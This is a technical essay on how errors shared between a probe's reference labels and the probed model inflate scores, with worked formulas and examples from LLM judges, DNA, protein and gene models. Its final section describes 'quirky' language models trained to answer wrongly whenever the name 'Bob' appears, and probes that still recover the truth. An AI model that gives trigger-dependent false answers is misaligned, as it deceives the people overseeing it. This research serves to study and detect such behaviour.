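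*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. CAPA is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by the largest value that difference could take. For yes-or-no answers without probabilities, the earlier example has an expected agreement of 0.82 and an observed agreement of 0.96, so CAPA is 0.14/0.18 = 0.78. The score would equal the true accuracy if CAPA were 0.44.

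Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41%) on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Shared errors can therefore raise a model's score enough to rank it above a more accurate one.

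*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides the most useful measurements for yes-or-no labels. It asked language models which of two responses was better and compared their answers with trusted labels. If two judges have the same error rate *e* and their errors have correlation *r*, each repeats a share e + r(1 − e) of the other's errors. The last three columns of the table use this formula to calculate what would happen if one judge supplied the reference for another.

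| Judges and benchmark | Accuracy | Error correlation | Errors repeated | Score | Score if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, RewardBench | 66% | 0.20 | 47% | 64% | 55% |
| Gemini, RewardBench | 87% | 0.42 | 50% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 60% | 94% | 85% |
| Open-weight, PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.29 | 54% | 68% | 55% |
| Gemini, PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.32 | 56% | 69% | 55% |
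| GPT, Claude and Grok, PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 72% | 84% | 59% |

Shared errors raise the score by at least 9 points in every row, compared with independent errors. On RewardBench this mostly cancels the points lost to wrong labels, so the score is close to the true accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the score for GPT, Claude and Grok would be about 13 points too high. These three models come from different companies, so choosing a reference from another company doesn't ensure that its errors are independent.

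Combining several models helps less than one would expect from their number. Hossain and colleagues estimate that ten open-weight judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions in each of two test sets, far more than their pairwise correlations would predict. A majority vote, such as the one Kantamneni and colleagues used to check the CoLA labels, can't correct an error that every model makes.

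Numerical predictions can share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three language models on 568 forecasting questions. If one model served as the reference for another with equally large errors, the measured mean squared error would be less than half the true value. Part of the correlation probably reflects surprising events that no forecaster could have predicted, and such events would not affect properties such as depth.

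### How far the measurements apply to probes

These figures apply most directly when one language model labels text and a researcher probes another. Even then, they describe the models' answers, not what a probe reads from their activations. The models in these comparisons also did not train on each other's answers, while a probe trains on the reference's labels and can learn its errors directly. This could make shared errors more common in probing, though a linear probe may be too simple to learn some of them.

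The figures are only a warning for protein and image models, because two chatbots' errors on exam questions don't indicate how often ESM-2 and AlphaFold are wrong about the same contact.

Wrong labels in the benchmarks can also make models appear to share more errors than they do. Suppose two judges are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, and 3% of the benchmark's labels are wrong. Both judges usually give the right answer where the label is wrong, and this is scored as a shared error. Each would then appear about 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the ten open-weight judges. But those judges make many errors of their own, so the test doesn't show what happens with more accurate ones.

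*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found real examples of this problem among more than 12,000 exam questions. All 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 of them did so on six others. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

### When a related reference is good enough

Labels that share a source with the probed model can still be correct. In the formula, the score can exceed the true accuracy by at most *e*, the share of labels that are wrong, and this happens when the probe repeats every error in the reference. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a measured accuracy of 93% means the true accuracy is at least 90%, however closely the reference and the probed model are related.

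An accurate related reference can therefore give a better estimate than a less accurate independent one. If a probe is right 90% of the time, a related reference with 3% errors gives it a score of at most 93%, while an independent reference with 10% errors gives it 82%. But a researcher who knows the independent reference's error rate can correct the score back to 90%. Correcting for shared errors also requires knowing *j*, which is usually harder to find out.

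The limit of *e* applies to accuracy but not to F1. In the earlier example with 100 binding-site amino acids among 10,000, only about 1% of the reference labels were wrong. A probe that reproduced all the reference labels would have a measured F1 of 1.0 but a true F1 of 0.67.

A low average error rate can also hide a group of inputs with many wrong labels. If a reference is 97% correct but all its errors fall on the 10% of proteins with the fewest relatives, 30% of the labels in that group are wrong. The defence based on accuracy would then hold for claims about proteins in general, but not for claims about proteins with few relatives.

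### When the model is better than its reference

A probe whose error rate is less than half the reference's can't repeat half of the reference's errors, so its measured accuracy must be lower than its true accuracy. For example, a probe that is right 98% of the time can score at most 92% against a reference that is right 90% of the time. A probe on AlphaZero could be underrated in this way, because AlphaZero may judge king safety better than Stockfish's formula does.

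When Kim and colleagues used one language model's answers to score other models, the scores were too high for models less accurate than the one supplying the answers and too low for more accurate ones. The more accurate models lost a point whenever they were right and the reference answer was wrong.

Hossain and colleagues' figures show how large the second effect can be. On RewardBench, the leading models were right 89% of the time on average and the open-weight models 66%, and the correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07. A typical leading model and a typical open-weight model would therefore agree on about 65% of cases. That is close to the open-weight model's true accuracy but 24 points below the leading model's.

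Missing labels can have the same effect. Lu and colleagues describe the scores of RumiFold's features as lower bounds, because they counted every missing Swiss-Prot annotation as a negative. That description is reasonable if the features respond to real sites that Swiss-Prot doesn't list. But RumiFold also trained on Swiss-Prot's annotations. If that training led it to miss the same sites, the model and the labels would share those errors, and the scores could be too high.

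## Checking a reference against independent evidence

To correct a probe's score for shared errors, a researcher has to find out how common those errors are from other evidence, such as a second reference, expert judgments or data with known answers. The checks that take the least work need no new labels, so it makes sense to run them first.

### Baselines

A researcher can train the same kind of probe on the raw input and on the activations of a randomised copy of the network. If the probe on the raw input scores as well as the one on the trained network, a probe can predict the labels without the network. The score on the randomised copy shows how much of the trained network's score doesn't depend on training.

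*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for DNA models, includes randomised copies. Its probes have to distinguish bacterial DNA from the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses the counts of true and false positives and negatives:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

MCC is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. If both classes are equally common and the probe makes as many errors on one as on the other, it equals 2 × accuracy − 1. The table gives the MCC of linear probes on the longest DNA fragments that the benchmark used for each model.

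| Model | Trained | Randomised copy |
|---|---|---|
| GENERanno | 0.979 | 0.418 |
| Evo 2 | 0.974 | 0.704 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 0.951 | 0.583 |
| megaDNA | 0.910 | 0.260 |
| Caduceus | 0.835 | 0.723 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.734 | 0.650 |

Evo 2 and GENERanno score almost the same, but a probe on a randomised Evo 2 is right about 85% of the time, compared with 71% for a randomised GENERanno. A reader who saw only the first column would overestimate how much Evo 2's training contributed.

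*LAMBDA* also tested its classifiers on fragments with their letters shuffled, which preserves the letter counts but destroys the sequence. The MCC fell to between 0 and 0.13, so the classifiers don't rely mainly on letter counts. A classifier that called every unfamiliar fragment "bacterial" would also have an MCC of zero, so this test isn't quite a raw-input baseline. Training a probe on the letter counts would directly measure how much they predict.

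Neither baseline detects shared errors. In the earlier example, a probe with a true accuracy of 0.90 scored 0.96 because it shared errors with a reference that was wrong on 10% of inputs. Suppose a probe on the randomised copy is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, so it scores 0.66 against the same reference. The measured gap is then 30 points but the true gap is 20, so the shared errors exaggerate the first probe's advantage over the baseline.

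### A second reference made another way

Labels from a different source can reveal mistakes that the first reference and the probe share. They can also show whether a result holds beyond the data that produced it, as with Evo 2's feature for prophages, which are phage DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome.

Brixi and colleagues found this feature with geNomad, a program that combines searches for known viral genes with a neural network. They chose the SAE feature whose average activation differed most between the regions geNomad marked in 100 random genomes and the surrounding bacterial DNA. They then compared the feature with the prophages that a separate database, RefSeq, lists for *E. coli*.

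The feature is also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of DNA that bacteria copy from phages and other invaders. It stayed active when Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers, so they concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and hasn't simply memorised phage sequences. But a scrambled spacer is not phage DNA, so the feature evidently responds to something broader than prophages.

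*LAMBDA* tests Evo 2's feature on a larger set of 386 prophages that experts had located in 80 bacterial genomes. About 300 come from a dataset that developers of prophage search programs have used widely. The developers of one such program, PHASTER, annotated another 23 by hand, and a later study supplied 63. In some genomes the feature was active cleanly within the prophages, while in others it was noisy or active in unrelated places. The feature's average MCC was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations.

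The single feature therefore did nearly as well as the classifier on average, but a result from *E. coli* would not have predicted its performance on other genomes. *LAMBDA* suggests that Evo 2 may have seen too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or that it spreads the information over several features. The experts' annotations may also be less complete for some genomes.

The test data mattered more than the choice between feature and classifier. The classifier's MCC was 0.944 on fragments of 2,000 letters and 0.680 on whole genomes. For the fragments, *LAMBDA* excluded bacterial genomes that closely matched known phages. Whole genomes contain decayed prophages and other mobile DNA that are much harder to tell apart from intact prophages.

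The experts' labels are not fully independent of the older search programs. These programs look for genes that resemble known phage genes, and annotators have long depended on similar tools and databases. If the annotators and the programs missed an unfamiliar prophage for the same reason, a DNA model that found it would be marked wrong. The comparison, in which geNomad (MCC 0.794) and PHASTER (0.786) scored higher than any DNA model, may therefore favour the older programs.

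A second reference is generally informative only where it disagrees with the first, which is why checking AlphaFold against seven crystal structures showed so little. If both references make the same mistake, as Swiss-Prot and InterPro might, a probe can score well against both and still be wrong.

### An experiment as the second reference

A database match can also support a weaker claim than the one a researcher wants to make. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, made comparisons first with databases and then with experiments. The study examined Geneformer, a network trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. For each cell, Geneformer takes as input a list of genes ranked by activity.

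Kendiukhov trained an SAE on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and took the 20 genes that activated each feature most strongly. A feature counted as matched if these genes overlapped significantly with at least one entry in any of five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. Of the 82,525 features, 52.4% were matched.

This is an easier test than an F1 above 0.5. If a pathway contains 1% of all genes, an average of 0.2 of a feature's 20 genes would fall in it by chance. An overlap of five genes would then be significant even after correcting for several thousand pathways, although the other 15 genes lie outside the pathway. Kendiukhov doesn't report how many features match in a randomised copy of Geneformer.

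The experiments used CRISPRi, a technique that lowers the activity of a chosen gene. Kendiukhov took published data on 100 genes targeted this way, with 20 cells for each, and compared Geneformer's features in these cells with its features in untreated cells. Of the 100 genes, 48 encode transcription factors whose targets appear in TRRUST, a database of gene regulation. If Geneformer had learned which genes a transcription factor controls, lowering the activity of the factor's gene should mostly change the features for the factor's targets.

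At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes. But the changed features matched a transcription factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 factors (6.2%), well below the 30% that Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success. Training the SAE on cells from several tissues raised the number to 5 (10.4%). None of the original 3 was among these 5, so the increase could easily be chance.

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but little about which genes control which. The database matches couldn't have shown this, because genes in the same pathway often rise and fall together regardless of what controls them. But the low percentage in the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears, because on average only 2.5 features changed per gene, which leaves few genes to compare with the targets, and TRRUST lists only a fraction of the true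 targets.

All the treated cells also came from one leukaemia cell line, where a factor may not control the targets researchers found in other cells. Kendiukhov doesn't report whether the measured activity of the listed targets changed in these cells. If it didn't, even a model that represented gene regulation perfectly would have failed the test.

### Expert labels for a random sample

The most direct way to estimate shared errors is to have experts relabel some of the test items without seeing the reference labels or the probe's predictions. The sample has to be random, because relabeling only the items on which the probe and the reference disagree would miss every shared error.

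In the example with a score of 0.96 and a true accuracy of 0.90, a test set of 10,000 items would contain 800 shared errors. The probe and the reference would disagree on 400 items, and each would be right on 200 of them. If experts corrected the reference on these 400 items, the 800 shared errors would remain unchecked, and the score would rise to 0.98, further from the true accuracy. For a yes-or-no property, correcting only the disagreements can never lower the score.

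Medical researchers call this procedure discrepancy analysis and typically advise against it, according to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a more cautious use of such data. A new test for respiratory infections and an established one disagreed on 86 results, and a third test agreed with the new one on 55 of them. The researchers reported this but changed no results, because the third test also makes errors and they had used it only on disagreements.

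*LAMBDA* also reviewed disagreements, examining 305 regions that at least two models had marked as prophages but the experts had not. It judged 22 of them likely phages and 92 possible ones. The paper concludes that the reference is incomplete and that the models' MCC scores are therefore conservative. The review supports the first conclusion but can't establish the second, because it did not look for prophages that both the experts and the models had missed, or for wrong entries in the reference that the models had repeated.

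With a random sample, a researcher can correct the score for both kinds of error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining a small set of trusted measurements with many machine predictions. For a probe, the reference labels take the place of the predictions:

estimated accuracy = agreement with the reference on the large set + (expert-based score − reference-based score, both on the sample)

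Suppose the probe agrees with the reference on 96% of a large test set. Experts relabel 500 random items, on which the probe scores 0.95 against the reference and 0.89 against the experts. The estimate is

0.96 + (0.89 − 0.95) = 0.90

The term in brackets is an average over the 500 items. An item contributes −1 if the probe matches only the reference, +1 if it matches only the experts, and 0 otherwise. If the two scores differ on 10% of items, the variance per item is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The standard error is √(0.0964/500), or about 0.014, so a 95% interval is roughly 0.87 to 0.93. The large set adds very little uncertainty if it has many thousands of items.

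In this example the method doesn't improve precision, because the experts' 500 labels alone would give a standard error of 0.014. The large set helps when the reference is better. For example, if the two scores differed on only 2% of items, equally often in each direction, the standard error would be about 0.006. Getting a standard error that small from expert labels alone would take about 2,400 labels.

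*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that reduces the reference's influence when it is unreliable. The estimate becomes the expert-based score plus λ times the difference between the reference-based scores on the large set and on the sample. In the example, the best λ is about 0.5, which gives an accuracy of 0.895 and a standard error of 0.013.

The method's intervals are valid without assumptions about the model that supplied the predictions, so they hold even if the reference is circular. But *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the predictions must not depend on the data used for the estimate. If the parser that made the reference had been trained on the experts' 500 labels, it would be unusually accurate on those items and the correction would be too small. For the same reason, the probe must not be trained on those labels.

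A simple random sample contains few examples of a rare property. If 1% of amino acids belong to binding sites, a sample of 500 will include only about five of them. Sampling randomly within each of the four combinations of probe and reference labels, then weighting each result by the size of its group, is more efficient. The group that both the probe and the reference label "no" is still a problem because it is so large. If it contains 9,800 amino acids and experts check 100 at random, each binding-site amino acid they find adds 98 to the estimated number missed.

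Cancer screening trials have a similar problem, because people who test negative seldom have further procedures that would reveal a missed tumour. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* finds that, when these trials use two tests in series, the bias depends partly on how often both tests miss the same case.

Having experts relabel the data can't detect errors that the experts share with the probe, such as the parser errors they miss when correcting a parser's output. Experts also can't see from a protein's sequence whether it binds another molecule, so checking the labels for some properties requires an assay.

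### Several imperfect references

If trusted labels aren't available, a researcher can compare several imperfect references. *Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests* did this with four tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea. It scored each test against the majority result of the other three, so no test helped produce its own reference. This reduces the influence of any single test's errors, but the majority can still be wrong.

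Latent-class estimation treats the true label as unknown and estimates each labeller's error rates from how often the labellers agree. With three labellers and a yes-or-no property, the eight possible combinations of answers give seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns: the property's prevalence and each labeller's error rates on positive and negative examples.

The calculation is simpler if each labeller makes errors equally often on both classes. Let *c* be twice the agreement between two labellers, minus one. If their errors are independent, *c* equals (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. Combining the three pairs gives

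(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

Circularity breaks the independence assumption. Suppose the labellers are the probe, its reference and an unrelated third source, with true accuracies of 90%, 90% and 80%. If all errors were independent, the formula would recover these values. But if the probe and the reference share enough errors to agree on 96% of items, the formula gives 98% for each of them, which is too high, and 75% for the independent source, which is too low.

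With only three labellers, the frequencies contain no spare information for testing the assumption. With a fourth, it can be tested, because different combinations of three should give the same accuracy for the probe if the assumption holds. If they don't, at least one pair probably shares errors, and knowing where each reference came from can suggest which pair. However, if all four labellers learned from the same data, the estimates could agree and still be wrong.

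### Labels added after training

A model can't have learned a label that didn't exist when it was trained. For a network trained on Swiss-Prot annotations, such as RumiFold, a researcher could compare the training release with a later one and score the probe only on the new labels. A much lower score on the new labels than on the old ones would suggest that the network had memorised some of the old labels, unless the new cases were also harder.

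The date alone isn't enough, because many new labels are copies of old ones that a rule has transferred to a related protein. The researcher should therefore keep only new labels with experimental evidence codes and exclude proteins with close relatives in the training data. A curator may also add a finding years after its publication, so a language model may have been trained on the paper before the label appeared. This matters little for ESM-2, which is trained only on protein sequences.

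New labels could also test whether InterPLM's apparent false positives are gaps in Swiss-Prot. Suppose a later release adds experimental binding-site labels to 5% of the unlabelled amino acids that a feature had flagged, and to 0.1% of the rest in the same proteins. This would be good evidence that the feature had found real sites before curators recorded them. More than 5% of the flagged amino acids could be binding sites, because nobody would have tested most of those still unlabelled.

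For the same reason, a time split is more useful for estimating recall than precision. Even the recall estimate applies only to the kinds of protein that biologists have recently chosen to study. A new label can also repeat an old error if the new experiment has the same flaw as earlier ones.

### Labels that are exact by construction

Some labels, like those for the Othello board, contain no errors because a program computes them from the process that created the input. A program that turns a written score into audio can record which notes sound at each moment. Rendering software can give the distance to every surface in an artificial scene, including the mirrors and glass that depth cameras often measure incorrectly. Because these labels have no errors for the probe to share, its score equals its accuracy on those data.

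Exact labels could improve the depth experiments on image generators. A researcher could add noise to rendered scenes and pass them through Stable Diffusion, much as King and colleagues did with real footage and Veo 3. This would provide exact depth for the rendered scenes, but not for scenes that Stable Diffusion generates from scratch.

It is harder to tell whether a result on synthetic data holds for natural data. Rendered rooms and computer-generated music are usually simpler and more regular than real ones, and a probe can exploit that. If the renderer adds haze in proportion to distance, a probe might use haze instead of depth and still score perfectly. The network may also process synthetic inputs poorly because its training data contained few of them, so a low score doesn't show that the network fails to represent the same information for natural inputs.

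One solution is to train the probe on synthetic data and test it on natural data with separately made labels. A probe trained on rendered depth can't have learned a camera's errors from its training labels, so a high score on real footage would be hard to attribute to label errors. Marigold transferred well from rendered to real images, but its training changed the network, and a linear probe on frozen activations may not transfer as well.

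This approach works only for properties a program can compute, such as whether DNA contains a motif, not whether a protein binds there in a living cell.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

When a model's output matches a correct reference, a probe could be detecting the truth or only what the model is about to output. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, separated the two by training models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice".

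The experiment used 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions, each with correct labels and a rule for Bob's answers. In addition problems, Bob accepts a result if its first digit is one higher than it should be, so he considers 12 + 30 = 52 true. Asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he answers "yes" if its longitude is positive, so he wrongly answers "no" for New York. Mallen and colleagues trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, producing 96 models.

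They then trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, and tested them on prompts with Bob. A probe's output would change with the name if it had learned to read the model's answer, but not if it had learned to read the correct answer.

Mallen and colleagues measured the result as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

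(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC, measured against the correct answers, of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts. On average, the ceiling was 0.89 and the floor was 0.53. The best method was logistic regression on activations from two versions of each prompt, one ending in each possible answer. It recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling, or an AUROC of about 0.85. Ordinary logistic regression on the last token of the prompt recovered 81%.

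In a harder test, probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions had to answer the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79. The share recovered ranged from 40% for science questions to 92% for hemispheres, excluding two datasets where the floor and ceiling were too close for a meaningful percentage. Errors in the reference can't explain the overall result, because the method also recovered between 49% and 88% on the five arithmetic datasets, which have exact labels.

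Probes on middle layers usually followed the correct answer, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC margin over chance was at least 95% of the best layer's margin. They could choose this layer using only Alice's prompts, where labels are trustworthy.

They also trained probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and tested them on Alice's prompts. There the model switched to the correct answers, but the probes tended to keep predicting Bob's. A probe trained on a flawed labeller's answers can therefore learn the labeller's errors and repeat them even where the model answers correctly.

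This is strong evidence that a probe can track the truth when a model's output doesn't, at least in models trained this way. The base models had probably learned many of the correct answers before this additional training, which changed the weights only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights, the best method recovered 69% of the gap in the harder test, compared with 76% when the same models were changed only slightly.

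A better probe may not be able to correct errors that a protein model shares with its reference. If ESM-2 and AlphaFold both wrongly predict a contact from a pattern of coevolution, ESM-2 may never have represented the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation for language models. A model might rely for every question on a process that matches the truth only on questions people can check, and training a probe on those questions would not favor the truth over that process's output.
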